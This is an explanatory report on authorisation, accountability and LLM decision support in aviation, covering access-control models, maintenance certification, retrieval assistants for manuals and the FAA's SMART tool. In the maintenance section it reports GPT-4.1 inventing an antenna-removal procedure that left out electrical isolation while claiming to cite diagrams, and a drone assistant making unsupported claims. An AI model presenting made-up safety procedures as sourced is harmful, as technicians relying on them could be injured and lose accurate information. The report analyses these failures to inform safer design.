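# Role-based authorisation and accountability in AI decision support for safety-critical operations

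## Identity, permission and accountability: the basic ideas

Decision support is software that gives a person information or a recommendation they may act on. Pilots, doctors and air traffic controllers have used it for decades, for example as collision alerts and drug-dose warnings. Some newer products run on large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on text that answer questions and can operate software tools. In safety-critical work, where a wrong act can injure or kill, an organisation needs more than good advice, because correct instructions for replacing a valve are useful to an engineer authorised to do the work but hazardous if a passer-by follows them.

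An organisation that installs an AI decision support system has four questions to settle: who is asking, what that person may see or do, which approved procedure governs the task, and who is accountable for the result. An approved procedure is one that the regulator, the manufacturer or the operator has accepted for that task. Computer security has a mature theory of the first two questions, and aviation has long practice with the last two. The two fields use some of the same words differently, which causes confusion. To a security engineer, "authorisation" usually means access to data, while to an aircraft engineer it can mean the right to sign for a repair.

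### Passing one test and failing another

Authentication establishes that a user is who they claim to be. Authorisation determines whether that person may see an output or take an action. In *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, written for US federal agencies, Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) warn against confusing the two. A baggage handler who logs in with his own card passes authentication but still cannot open the maintenance records. An engineer who works under a colleague's login may be authorised to do the job, but the log will record the wrong person.

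Competence, the knowledge and skill to do a task, is also distinct from the authority to do it. Hu and colleagues give the example of a woman who works as a gate guard for one company during the week and as a shift manager for another at weekends. She knows how to guard a gate but has no authority to do so for her weekend employer. UK aviation law makes the same distinction. The Civil Aviation Authority's *145.A.30 Personnel Requirements* covers cases where a fault grounds an aircraft away from its main base and no suitable certifying staff (the people who may sign an aircraft back into service) are on hand. If no approved organisation is available there, the maintenance contractor may use an outsider with at least five years' experience and a valid licence for that aircraft type. Even with those qualifications, the outsider needs a one-off authorisation from the contractor, which must report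 it to the regulator within seven days and have an approved organisation re-check any work that could affect flight safety.

People can also remain authorised after their competence has lapsed. A hospital clerk's job title may still give her access to patient records long after her privacy training has expired. A person can also be both authorised and competent but off duty. An air traffic controller who hands over her position at two o'clock is just as skilled and well licensed five minutes later, but a colleague now controls the traffic, and an instruction from her would interfere with that colleague's work.

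### Authority, responsibility and accountability

Authority is the recognised power to make a decision or give an order. Responsibility is the duty to carry out a task, and its holder can delegate it. Accountability is the obligation to answer for the outcome, and it stays with the person who delegates the task. The insurance broker Gallagher (2026) likewise states in its guidance on aviation safety management that delegating a function does not transfer accountability. A manager who tells a technician to inspect an engine uses authority to delegate a responsibility. If the technician misses a crack, the manager must still explain why that technician had the job, with that training and that much time.

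Official documents do not always use these terms as defined here. ICAO (2018), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, tells governments in its *Safety Management Manual* that they may delegate safety tasks to another state, a regional body or even a trade association, but that the state "retains the responsibility" for proper performance. This is the same idea under a different word, so anyone comparing rulebooks has to check which duties are delegated and which are kept, whatever they are called.

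Civil aviation places accountability at the top of the company. A British maintenance organisation must appoint an accountable manager with the corporate authority to ensure that it can pay for and carry out all its maintenance properly. That manager nominates people to run the maintenance, monitor compliance and manage safety processes, all of whom need relevant experience and direct access to the manager. The accountable manager needs only a basic understanding of the regulation. According to guidance in the CAA's *AMC1 145.A.30(a) Personnel requirements*, the post normally goes to the chief executive, who need not know technical matters because the organisation's manual defines the maintenance standards. Airlines have the same arrangement under the CAA's *ORO.GEN.210 Personnel requirements*. The American counterpart is the accountable executive, who under the Code of Federal Regulations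 (2024) is the final authority over the company's authorised operations.

The reason for making someone accountable for work they cannot judge seems to be that they control the budget. Understaffed shifts and missing tools usually result from budget decisions, and a chief engineer without control of the budget could always blame a lack of funding.

British military aviation has a different model, the duty holder. Under *RA 1020*, a UK Military Aviation Authority regulation, the head of each armed service is a duty holder by position and appoints more junior duty holders by name from among experienced operators. Each appointee formally accepts the post. A duty holder is personally and legally accountable for risk to life within a defined area of flying, and decides how much of that risk to accept. If nobody can show that the risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, the duty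 holder should stop routine flying.

The chain of duty holders runs parallel to the ordinary chain of command, and commanders may not direct or try to influence a duty holder on air safety. Budget planners can overrule a duty holder's objection, but a named senior official must take responsibility for that decision on the record. Even then, nobody can oblige the duty holder to accept the risk.

A commander in the field, however, may need aircraft to fly outside the limits that the duty holder has set. The duty holder can agree to change the limits and remain accountable for the operating risk. Or the commander can order the flight anyway. That order is a recognisable point at which accountability for the operating risk passes from the duty holder to the commander, who must be ready to justify taking the risk, afterwards if there was no time before.

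*RA 1032* covers suppliers separately. The head of a supporting organisation is not ultimately responsible for keeping the risk tolerable, but is individually accountable to the duty holder for the service and must report any change that could add risk. The article gives the example of a firm that supplies in-flight magazines, which have no effect on air safety. If the same firm supplies passenger safety cards or aeronautical publications for the crew, the supplier's duties apply because these do affect safety. Supplying information that affects air safety is therefore enough to make a firm subject to the duties. By that reasoning, they would also apply to a vendor of advisory software for aircrew, though the article does not mention AI.

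### Role-based access control

Computer systems usually control what a person may do through role-based access control (RBAC), which assigns permissions to roles and roles to people. According to NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, commercial products based on its RBAC model date from 1994, and the model became an American standard in 2004. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) sets out the formal version.

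They start with a set of users U, a set of roles R and a set of permissions P. A user is a human being. A role is a job function, such as dispatcher or licensed engineer. A permission is an approval to perform an operation on a protected object, and for most purposes one can write it as a pair: (read, maintenance record). Two relations tie the sets together:

- UA ⊆ U × R, the user assignment. If (u, r) is in UA, user u holds role r.
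- PA ⊆ P × R, the permission assignment. If (p, r) is in PA, role r carries permission p.

Both are many-to-many: one person can hold several roles, and several roles can carry the same permission. Logging in opens a session s, which belongs to a single user. In it the user activates some or all of the roles that UA allows. Call that set active(s). The access rule is then short:

*The system allows operation op on object ob in session s if and only if some role r in active(s) satisfies ((op, ob), r) ∈ PA.*

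A user assigned a role can use its permissions only while the role is active. A supervisor who logs in to do clerical work can leave the supervisor role switched off, which limits the damage from a mistake. Roles also save work when an employee changes jobs, because an administrator can replace one role with another instead of removing each old permission individually.

Ferraiolo and colleagues restrict users to people for simplicity. Hu and colleagues let a program make requests too, as long as a person or organisation with the necessary authority stands behind each operation. (How much authority an AI system may hold for itself is a further issue, which Europe's draft aviation rules approach by sorting systems into levels.)

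Separation of duties is a rule that no one person may complete two steps meant to check each other. In role-based access control (RBAC), it is written as a pair (rs, n), where rs is a set of roles and n is at least 2. The static version forbids any user to hold n or more of the roles in rs. For example, a company might set n to 3 for the four roles in its purchasing process, so that nobody can hold more than two of them. The dynamic version lets a user hold the conflicting roles but not activate n or more of them at the same time. Ferraiolo and colleagues describe a cashier who is also entitled to act as cashier supervisor. To switch, she must drop the cashier role, which forces her to close the cash drawer first.

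Separation of duties, in which one person acts and another checks, is said to make fraud and major errors impossible without deliberate collusion. That is roughly right for fraud but too strong for error, because two honest people who read the same wrong figure on the same screen can both approve it without colluding. Where one piece of software advises both people, the second signature may be a much weaker safeguard than it appears.

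### Adding time, place and qualification

Roles are poorly suited to permissions that depend on circumstances. An operator with ten job functions, twenty airports and three shifts would need 600 roles to cover every combination, even before accounting for training. Practitioners call this role explosion. Attribute-based access control avoids it by checking, at the time of each request, attributes of the person (job, qualification, date of last training), the object (type, owner, status) and the surroundings (time, location, threat level). *LLMAC* (Zisad, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who may open patient records only during working hours and inside the hospital.

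In the same work, RBAC decided only 14.5 per cent of test requests correctly, against 58.5 per cent for attribute rules. These figures are weak evidence because the requests came from a synthetic homework-marking system with conditions that plain roles cannot express, such as "the reviewer is not the author", and because random guessing would get about half of any set of allow-or-deny decisions right.

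Attribute rules are only as reliable as the records behind them. A duty roster that nobody has updated since Friday can produce wrong answers on Monday, with no sign that they are wrong. Hu and colleagues suggest attaching a freshness score to each attribute.

### A worked example: closing a runway

In this invented case, an airport's camera software detects what looks like metal debris and displays a proposal to close the runway. Three people are logged in. Amir drives a baggage tug and needs to know about closures because they change his route. Beth inspects runways, and Carla is the airport's duty manager. There are three possible actions: reading the proposal, confirming that the debris is real, and ordering the closure. Real airports divide authority over these actions in their own ways.

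| Person | Active role | Read | Confirm | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | Driver | Yes | No | No |
| Beth | Runway inspector | Yes | Yes | No |
| Carla | Duty manager | Yes | No | Yes |

If Amir presses "confirm", the system looks for the pair (confirm, proposal) among the permissions of his one active role, finds only (read, proposal), and refuses the request. Beth's press and Carla's order both succeed.

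The rule works so far, but it doesn't stop Carla from ordering the closure before Beth has looked, because roles don't specify the sequence of actions. Preventing this requires an attribute of the proposal, "confirmed", which the system checks before it accepts an order.

Suppose Beth sometimes stands in for Carla at night. Static separation over the two roles would forbid this. Dynamic separation would allow it, but would also allow Beth to confirm as inspector, drop that role, activate Carla's and order the closure herself, because she never has both roles active at once. To keep two people in the process, the airport has to add a condition that the person who orders the closure is not the person who confirmed.

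A fuller rule would allow the order if the user's active role is duty manager, the roster shows her on shift at this airport, her training is in date, and a different person has confirmed the debris. This is much better, but it introduces a new danger. Suppose Carla's relief is stuck in traffic, so she stays past six o'clock, when the roster shows her as off duty. If she orders the closure, the system refuses, and aircraft go on landing over the debris. Refusing in case of doubt, which is usually the safe choice for a confidential file, can be dangerous on a runway.

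### Why permission to read does not settle who may act

Amir's case exposes a deeper gap in access control. He is allowed to read the proposal, but he then radios a taxiing crew that the runway is closed. The system was right to let him read it, and no access rule failed, because everything he did afterwards happened outside the software.

Access control was developed for a different problem from the control of advice. Hu and colleagues state its purpose as protecting objects, such as data, services and devices, from unauthorised operations. Ferraiolo and colleagues define an object as something that contains or receives information, or a resource that can run out, such as disk space. Sandhu (1998) recounts an earlier NIST study of 28 organisations whose needs helped to justify RBAC. Their concerns included personal privacy, financial assets, the confidence of customers and insurers, misuse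 of long-distance telephone lines, and adherence to professional standards. The last of these is the closest to a concern with the conduct of a person who already has the information. A check at the moment of reading is well timed to prevent disclosure, but any harm from advice comes later, when someone follows it.

A designer can close part of the gap by making the act itself an operation in the system. If the runway lights turn red only on a software command, then (order, closure) is a real permission with a real effect. This works only for actions that pass through a computer, not for a spoken instruction, a turned valve or an injection. For those actions, the designer can hide the advice from people who are not permitted to act on it, but then Amir would not know about a closure that concerns him. Alternatively, the system can route the proposal to the person entitled to decide on it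 and mark everyone else's copy as information only. Whether people respect the mark depends on training and supervision.

The formal model also leaves the other two of the four questions unanswered. Ferraiolo and colleagues include authority and responsibility in their verbal definition of a role, but the mathematics has no symbol for either. UA and PA together can establish that Carla was able to order the closure, but they do not record which procedure she should have followed, or who must answer if the debris turns out to be a shadow and a diverted aircraft runs short of fuel.

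## Aircraft maintenance assistants and the signature that releases an aircraft

Aircraft maintenance has long answered the two questions that role-based access control leaves open. Approved data set out the procedure, and a named person signs for the work before the aircraft flies. Researchers and software firms now offer LLM assistants that can speed up searches of the manuals, but the signature still depends on what a qualified person has checked.

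### Who may do what in a hangar

Under European rules, a mechanic without a licence can change a wheel or run a test, but only certifying staff can issue the certificate of release to service that the aircraft then needs to fly. The UK CAA's *145.A.50 Certification of maintenance*, which Britain inherited from EU law, requires this certificate before flight after any maintenance. It also requires verification that the organisation has properly done all the work ordered, taking into account the availability and use of the maintenance data, and that no known non-compliance endangers flight safety. The certifying person signs on the organisation's behalf.

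The release certificate can consist of just the words "Part-145 release to service" in the technical log, the running record of an aircraft's faults and repairs. Part-145 is the European rule for maintenance organisations. According to the guidance in Sassofia's *EASA Part 145 Certification of Maintenance Audit EASA.145.A.50 R0* (2021), when this short wording is used, the log's introduction should include an example of the full statement. The certificate should also relate to a task in the manufacturer's or operator's instructions or in the maintenance programme. The signature therefore covers only the specified work and doesn't guarantee the rest of the aircraft.

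European licences divide the power to release aircraft according to the type of maintenance. Line maintenance is the lighter work between flights, and base maintenance is the heavier work that usually takes an aircraft out of service.

| Licence | What its holder may release |
|---|---|
| A | Minor scheduled line maintenance and simple repairs that the holder did personally |
| B1 | Structure, engines, mechanical and electrical systems; avionics only where a simple test is enough and there is no troubleshooting |
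| B2 | Avionics and electrical systems |
| B3 | Light, unpressurised aeroplanes with piston engines |
| C | The complete aircraft after base maintenance |

A 2018 regulation added further categories. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) lists the regulation in its *Interpretation and policy papers*, along with a March 2023 paper that sets out the agency's current policy on the roles of maintenance staff.

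Certifying staff need their employer's authorisation to sign, as well as a licence. Under EASA's *Part-145* guidance, a subcontractor's employee may issue the certificate only after the approved organisation has assessed that person's competence and authorised them. In the smallest firms, one person may be accountable manager, engineer and certifying staff. Under European guidance carried by ARLIS, an Armenian legal database, nobody may release anything while that person is away.

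American rules divide maintenance authority differently. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies mechanics for airframes, powerplants or both, without a separate avionics licence. A mechanic can approve an aircraft's return to service after many kinds of work, but must normally have done that kind of work before. After a major repair, the approval must generally come from someone who also holds an inspection authorisation, or from an approved repair station. At an airline, an authorised mechanic or repairman signs an airworthiness release or a log entry. As in Europe, the signature covers the work performed.

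### What counts as approved data

Approved maintenance data are the instructions that an organisation may lawfully work from. They include the manufacturer's manuals, instructions from firms that hold approvals for modifications, and airworthiness directives, which are mandatory orders from a regulator. The organisation must use the current revision and the parts that apply to the individual aircraft. Neither a colleague's notebook nor a paragraph that an LLM has composed from the manual is approved data, however good it is.

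Technicians follow and sign work cards step by step. Under the European rule on these cards, an organisation must either transcribe the approved data onto the card accurately or refer precisely to the maintenance task. An LLM's paraphrase does neither, but a search result that opens the right task and gives its reference number does the second.

Technicians want a paraphrase because manuals are slow to use. Ha, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Technician Search Burden*, cite estimates that technicians spend 20 to 40 per cent of their time finding and consulting maintenance information. One Airbus A320 job, involving the connector of an anti-skid brake sensor, required 62 sections of the manual and 11 other documents, about 6.25 pounds of paper. Keyword search is of limited help because manufacturers use different names for the same part, such as "washer" and "spacer", and a search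 for "bolt" returns far too many results. Some technicians start work without reading the full procedure. A tool that helps them find the right page quickly could therefore improve compliance as well as speed, which is probably the best argument for building one.

### How a manual assistant works

Asking an LLM without giving it the manual is a poor alternative. *CAMB* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on 6,974 multiple-choice maintenance questions covering 12 aircraft types, and overall scores ranged from 57 to 69 per cent. The models date from 2024 to mid-2025, so current ones probably do better. But no model can have learned a revision to the manual that the manufacturer issued after the model's training ended.

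Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) deals with this by fetching relevant passages before generating an answer. The usual method extracts the manual's text, cuts it into passages and converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. This loses most of what a diagram shows. Ha and colleagues instead treated the 961 pages of a Cessna 172 manual as images and computed embeddings for small patches of each page.

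When a technician types a question, the software computes an embedding *qᵢ* for each word or word fragment. It then scores each page *P*, with patches *pⱼ*, as follows:

*score(P) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · pⱼ)*

The software scores each page by finding the patch most similar to each fragment of the question and adding up those similarities. It keeps the five pages with the highest scores.

The designer can have the software stop at showing the pages or pass them to a second model that writes an answer. Ha and colleagues built both stages and used GPT-4.1 to write the answers.

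### The Cessna 172 test

Another LLM, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote 400 test questions with answers taken from the manual, a quarter each on procedures, diagrams, cautions and specifications. Two maintenance researchers and two FAA-certified mechanics with Cessna 172 experience then checked them. The retrieval results differ a good deal by type of question. (The percentages are shares of the correct pages, since a question can have more than one.)

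| Question type | Found with one page returned | Found with five pages returned |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | 73.5% | 95.0% |
| Diagram | 47.3% | 84.0% |
| Caution or safety | 77.5% | 94.5% |
| Specification | 77.5% | 100% |
| All | 69.0% | 93.4% |

This would work well for a technician willing to leaf through five pages. Results are worst for diagrams because they contain few words to match and because the manual restarts its figure numbering in every chapter, so "Figure 201" appears repeatedly.

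The written answers are harder to assess. Ha and colleagues report an average of 87.2 per cent "semantic similarity" to the reference answers on a sample of 100 questions, but not how many answers were right or wrong. The measure, BERTScore, matches each word of one answer to the most similar word of the other and averages the similarities. An answer with one wrong torque value could still score well because only that number would differ from the reference. One published answer gave a correct torque range of 450 to 500 inch-pounds but scored 86.6, slightly below the average.

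Ha and colleagues also did not time any technicians. An average query took about 17 seconds on a modest processor and cost just under one US cent, but they did not compare this with a person searching a PDF or a paper manual. No one has yet tested whether the system helps people do repairs correctly.

### Writing an answer or opening the page

One failure in the study shows why the choice between the two designs matters. When asked how to remove a VHF antenna, the software did not retrieve page 337 of the PDF, which has the procedure. It retrieved five wrong pages, including page 338, which has only a diagram of the installation, and GPT-4.1 made up a procedure from the drawings. The manual's procedure is to switch off the master switch, remove the four screws, move the antenna away from the fuselage and then disconnect the cable. The invented procedure left out the master switch step, which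 provides electrical isolation, and disconnected the cable at the base of the antenna before removing the screws. It also opened by citing "the provided figures and diagrams", which makes it look properly sourced.

A technician who saw only page 338 would have found a diagram without instructions and most likely turned back one page. The written answer concealed the same retrieval error.

Showing a single page can leave out a caution that appears later in the same task. In another test, a procedure for installing an avionics unit began on page 333 and continued on page 336, after two pages of figures. The relevant caution was on page 336, but the software retrieved page 333 and missed it because it indexes every page separately. A safer tool would open the complete task, so that a technician who reads on will reach the caution.

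*A Compliance-Preserving Retrieval System for Aircraft MRO Task Search* (Jo, 2026) describes a system for maintenance, repair and overhaul (MRO) that ranks maintenance tasks and leaves the technician to read the chosen one in the existing certified viewer. Ha and colleagues cite Jo's result as a 98 per cent cut in search time, with gains for both novices and experienced technicians, and note that the system searches only text. Search time is a much more practical measure than word similarity, but it doesn't show whether the technician found the right task or read it carefully.

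Some developers are taking the opposite approach. *Transforming Aircraft MRO with Agentic AI and Context Engineering* describes a set of autonomous agents that divide up damage detection, the choice of repair and the verification of compliance. The last two are close to what certifying staff sign for. The agents share one continually updated picture of the aircraft, so a mistake in it could cause errors in both the choice of repair and the compliance check.

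### Tools the manual doesn't name

Even a perfect retrieval system returns only what the manual contains, and manuals generally don't specify ordinary hand tools, so technicians choose them. Ha and Islam (2026), in *Beyond Maintenance Manual Multimodal RAG*, tried to fill this gap for a Lycoming piston engine. They went through the engine manual task by task, looked up the size of each bolt, screw and plug in the illustrated parts catalogue, and used published tables to convert sizes to tools. A quarter-inch bolt, for example, takes a 7/16-inch socket. They stored the results in a fixed lookup table. The LLM writes its answer from the manual, then a simple program finds the section or task named in the answer and adds the tools listed for it.

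Ha and Islam ran eight queries and judged the results themselves. Six tool sets were right and two were incomplete. For instance, the response to a query about cleaning procedures omitted the hand tools for cleaning the crankcase, because the program treated the answer as covering one task instead of the whole section. In another case the tools were right although the system had retrieved only part of the procedure, so a correct tool list is not evidence that the instructions above it are complete. The table also does not account for access, though a technician may need an extension or an offset drive to reach a bolt in a tight corner.

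A table seems sensible for this step because an engineer can inspect every row before anyone relies on it, which isn't possible with sentences that an LLM composes on demand. But the tool sizes come from general hardware standards, not the engine manual, so the screen should show them separately from the approved procedure.

### Reporting missing evidence

*A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance* (Immordino, Vaiuso and Righi, 2026) describes an assistant with tighter limits on what it may claim. Built with support from the Swiss aviation regulator, it is meant for people who prepare or review applications to fly drones. The model may use only retrieved passages of the regulations. Where these don't support a conclusion, it is instructed to name the gap and list what is missing. It may not issue approvals or binding interpretations.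 The system stores the passages and sources behind each answer so that a reviewer can reconstruct how the answer was produced.

These are good rules, but the model followed them only sometimes. When questions used the regulation's wording, retrieval was perfect, yet the retrieved text fully supported only half of the answers. The published breakdown doesn't categorise the other half. When questions used synonyms, the retrieved text fully supported a quarter of the answers.

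In a second test, the assistant classified five drone operations ten times each. Its classifications were consistent 91.7 per cent of the time, and its majority answers were right 81.8 per cent of the time. Accuracy was 66.6 per cent on the likely regulatory pathway, arguably the classification with the most legal weight. All of this is weak evidence because the team wrote and marked its own tests, the samples are tiny, and some percentages don't fit the sample size. With five operations, accuracy on any one classification should be a multiple of 20 per cent.

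Immordino and colleagues conclude that the system has to enforce the limits of human responsibility, because a written policy is not enough. Among other measures, they propose a separate check that matches each generated sentence to a retrieved passage and suppresses or flags any sentence without support. In a maintenance assistant, that check might have caught the invented antenna procedure.

### Forty minutes before departure

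Zhang and colleagues reproduce a real fault history that shows why a first suggestion should be treated as tentative. A crew reported that the weather radar was showing clouds in clear conditions. Engineers replaced the control panel and the transceiver, but the fault returned on a later flight. They found burn marks and replaced the antenna and its drive unit. Four days after the first report, another crew wrote "WX RADAR WORKING POOR". On the ninth day, engineers moved the transceiver to a different aircraft, and the fault moved with it.

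In a hypothetical case, the same symptom appears at the gate 40 minutes before an airliner is due to leave. Dev is a mechanic without a licence. Ewa has a B2 licence and her employer's authorisation for this aircraft type.

| Minutes left | What happens | Who may act | What the software must not decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | The captain writes the fault in the technical log | Flight crew | Whether the entry is a real defect |
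| 36 | Dev enters the tail number and symptom; the assistant lists likely troubleshooting tasks and opens the one he picks | Dev or Ewa | Which part has failed |
| 30 | Dev runs the test in the manual and the transceiver fails; the nearest spare is two hours away | Dev, under Ewa's supervision | Whether the result is within limits |
| 20 | Ewa looks for the radar in the minimum equipment list | Ewa or the captain | Whether the fault fits the entry and its conditions hold |
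| 12 | Dev switches off the radar as the list prescribes and fits a warning label; Ewa inspects both and signs | Ewa | Whether the work is done and the aircraft can be released |
| 6 | The captain reads the deferral and the latest forecast | The captain | Whether to accept the aircraft for this flight |

An operator's minimum equipment list sets out which items may be out of order for a limited time and the conditions for flying without them. The operator bases it on the manufacturer's master list, and the regulator approves it. Many entries give a standard repair deadline of 3, 10 or 120 days. In this example, the airline's entry allows ten days without weather radar if no thunderstorms are forecast on the route. European rules let either the pilot or certifying staff apply the list. For damage the list does not cover, such as a dent, certifying staff use approved data to decide whether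 the repair can wait.

Suppose that Frank, who has a B1 licence, is under the wing while Ewa is at another gate. He cannot release this job, because a B1 licence covers avionics work only if it requires no troubleshooting. A system with the right records could refuse his signature and call Ewa over. Some maintenance software may already make a related check. In AviationPros' *How Ramco Prioritizes Compliance While Pursuing Innovation in Maintenance ERP* (2026), a Ramco executive says that each task in the company's product lists the required skill and that the system enforces this requirement.

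Ewa might also notice a corroded connector while she inspects Dev's work. Under the UK CAA's published rule, she must get agreement from whoever is responsible for the aircraft's continuing airworthiness before fixing a new defect. The assistant could help by sending them her request with the task reference attached.

The captain's decision is separate from Ewa's. Her signature certifies only the maintenance. If a new forecast with six minutes to go shows storms on the route, the deferral no longer permits this flight, even though every maintenance step was correct. The captain may also refuse an aircraft that the list allows.

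Software can help at many steps without deciding anything. It can display the entry in the list, calculate the repair deadline and fetch the forecast. It might also help with log entries, which are often terse. *Evidence-Grounded Decision Support for Aircraft Line Maintenance* (2026) uses 4,430 records from an FAA database of service difficulties to develop a tool for sorting short defect reports, a much more limited task than diagnosing faults.

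### Where the chain breaks

An index is a copy of the manual as it stood on the day the index was built. The manual in the Cessna study is dated July 2007, which is suitable for measuring retrieval but too old for maintaining an aircraft today. Ha and colleagues point out that someone must rebuild the index whenever the manual changes. Until they do, an assistant that writes answers will keep giving old values without warning. One that opens the task in the controlled library will at worst lead to the wrong place in the current edition. A simple precaution is to compare the revision numbers of the index and the manual at every query and block the answer if they differ.

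The correct revision of a manual can still give the wrong instructions for a particular aircraft. The Cessna manual covers all 172s built from 1996 on, some with Garmin's integrated avionics and some without, yet the published example questions give no serial number. Aircraft in airline fleets also differ, and another company may have modified an aircraft under its own approval, with its own instructions. An assistant should therefore require the tail number and filter the tasks by it before it searches. A model's general fluency does not replace this filter. The best model in the tests by Zhang and colleagues scored 82 per cent on the A320's mechanical systems but 54 per cent on the Hawker 800XP, a business jet.

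Sometimes no approved instruction exists, for example when a crack exceeds the manual's repair limits. The technician then needs new data from the manufacturer or another approved designer, which can take hours or days. An LLM can produce a plausible repair in seconds by adapting a related task, much as GPT-4.1 did with the antenna. The delay makes such an answer especially tempting, but no approved data supports it, so the assistant should report the gap and direct the question to the people who can approve new data.

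The last break occurs when someone signs for work that nobody has properly checked, a problem that long predates AI. In June 1990, a windscreen blew out of a British Airways BAC One-Eleven as it climbed, and the airflow dragged the captain halfway through the opening. He survived. A shift maintenance manager had fitted the windscreen with 90 bolts, 84 of them too narrow, after matching them by eye to an old one instead of looking up the part number. He did the job alone and certified it himself, and nobody else had to inspect it. European rules now require some method of catching errors after critical tasks, often an independent inspection, which is a form of separation of duties.

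A quick and reliable parts search might have tempted that manager to look the number up. It would have done nothing about the missing second inspection. Newer software could even make this failure easier, if it fills in the work record and leaves the engineer only a button to press. An electronic signature shows whose account signed, and cannot show that its owner looked at the bolts. One partial remedy is to leave the measured values blank, so that whoever tightens a bolt has to type in the torque. A dishonest or exhausted technician can still copy the figure from the manual. (Software whose output nobody checks has to meet a higher standard, which Europe's draft rules for AI in aviation address.)

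## The FAA's SMART tool: recommendations for traffic managers

One person's signature releases an aircraft after maintenance, but several people at the FAA and the airline each approve part of a change to a flight's route. Since September 2026, some of these changes have started as software recommendations. The FAA says that humans remain in charge, but this is reassuring only if those people can check what they approve.

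### What SMART does

SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) is cloud software that predicts where traffic will exceed the capacity of an airport or a block of airspace. It then recommends changes to routes and departure times to prevent the congestion. According to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*, the contractor, Air Space Intelligence, has a 12-year contract worth nearly $876 million.

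The contract also covers a larger system, Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS), which will support the FAA's national Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia. The center balances traffic against capacity across the country. FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the contract announcement, describes SMART as an enhancement within FMDS that uses its data.

SMART combines about 200 data streams, including airline schedules, flight paths, weather, airport capacity and controller staffing. Some of its recommendations concern schedules weeks ahead. In CBS News' *Transportation Secretary Duffy on concerns of AI replacing air traffic controllers*, Sean Duffy gives the example of software that spots a bottleneck 45 days out and suggests moving some flights by five to ten minutes. Other recommendations concern the same day's weather. At the launch, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said the first uses were weather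 advisories to the Command Center and small changes to flight paths.

The FAA describes SMART as predictive AI. Some members of Congress worry that it could "hallucinate" safety-critical information, but that term usually applies to false statements by LLMs. A forecasting tool is more likely to fail by wrongly predicting when a storm will arrive or how many flights a runway can take.

### Fifty days to a national rollout

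The FAA began using SMART on 21 September in the airspace around Washington's three main airports: Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington. FOX 5 DC's *FAA set to test AI air traffic system at DC area airports* cites a Politico report that the trial would last 90 days. On 10 November, 50 days after the trial began, the FAA extended SMART to all 22 regional centres that control high-altitude traffic. In August, Duffy had expected to complete a phased rollout in spring 2027, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos usará IA en todo su espacio aéreo para reordenar vuelos* (2026).

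AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* reports one set of results published by the FAA. Over seven weeks, SMART helped to reroute 180 flights, or fewer than four a day. The average saving per flight was 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel, for a total of about 30 hours and 14,000 gallons. These savings are estimates, because nobody can observe how long a rerouted flight would have taken on its original route, and Infobae notes that the FAA did not explain its method.

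On 13 November, three days after the expansion, the FAA halted departures nationwide for several hours. Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026) reports 5,000 cancellations that day. The FAA blamed a telecommunications failure, and Air Space Intelligence denied any connection with its products. According to AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*, the FAA also ruled out SMART because the tool does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. If so, a person must relay each recommendation before it can affect a flight, which supports the agency's wider claim about human control.

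Twenty-four House Democrats gave the FAA from 24 November until 30 November to provide its plans for handling a SMART outage and the data it had used to validate the software. They also raised reports that the agency may have retaliated against employees who questioned the pace of the rollout. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would reply to the lawmakers directly, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*.

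### Authority over flow and authority to separate aircraft

SMART's recommendations are for traffic managers, who have a different job from air traffic controllers. A traffic manager looks at streams of flights, often hours ahead, and can delay departures, reroute traffic around a storm or increase the spacing between arrivals. A controller keeps individual aircraft apart from minute to minute, usually by at least five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically at high altitude.

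The FAA's order for controllers, *Air Traffic Control* (JO 7110.65), requires them to carry out traffic managers' measures in their own airspace, but gives separation priority over those measures. If a traffic manager's plan sends six flights through a gap between storms and the gap narrows, the controller can hold some of them back, and the traffic manager has no authority to make her send them through.

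This limits the harm from a bad recommendation, but flow errors can still affect safety. If SMART overestimates how many flights a block of airspace can take, the controller there may receive more aircraft than she can comfortably handle. She can still turn some away, but she has to do so under pressure because of a decision someone else made hours earlier.

FedScoop reports that SMART is meant to reduce delays and cancellations, not to improve safety. The FAA also expects it to ease controllers' workload, but bad recommendations could increase it. Controllers may have little spare capacity to handle such errors. WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* reports that the FAA is thousands of certified controllers short of full staffing and that many work mandatory overtime.

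### Following one recommendation to an aircraft

In a hypothetical case, forecasters expect storms south-west of Washington at five o'clock. SMART recommends that a flight from Dulles to Atlanta leave eight minutes late and take a more westerly route.

FAA specialists in Washington review the data and send the recommendation to the Command Center. The Command Center passes it to the local air traffic facility, whose management can "accept or pass", according to the FAA (quoted in MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*). The usual procedures for a route change then apply. The airline's dispatcher, who plans and monitors flights from the ground, checks the fuel and weather for the new route and revises the flight plan. The captain reviews it, and a controller issues the clearance to fly it.

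| Person | What they decide | How they can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| FAA specialist | Whether the data support the recommendation | Do not forward it |
| Command Center traffic manager | Whether the change suits traffic across the country | Do not pass it on |
| Local facility manager | Whether to use it in the facility's airspace | Decline it |
| Dispatcher | Whether the flight can safely use the route | Request another route, delay or cancel |
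| Captain | Whether to accept the flight and, later, the clearance | Refuse the release, or tell the controller "unable" |
| Controller | Whether the aircraft can fly the route clear of other traffic | Hold it or issue a different clearance |

If the local manager declines, the flight can keep its original route, but the dispatcher may not have that option. The Command Center labels its route advisories as required, recommended, planned or for information, and an airline cannot ignore a required route. This applies even when the route began as a SMART suggestion that the FAA adopted and issued as required.

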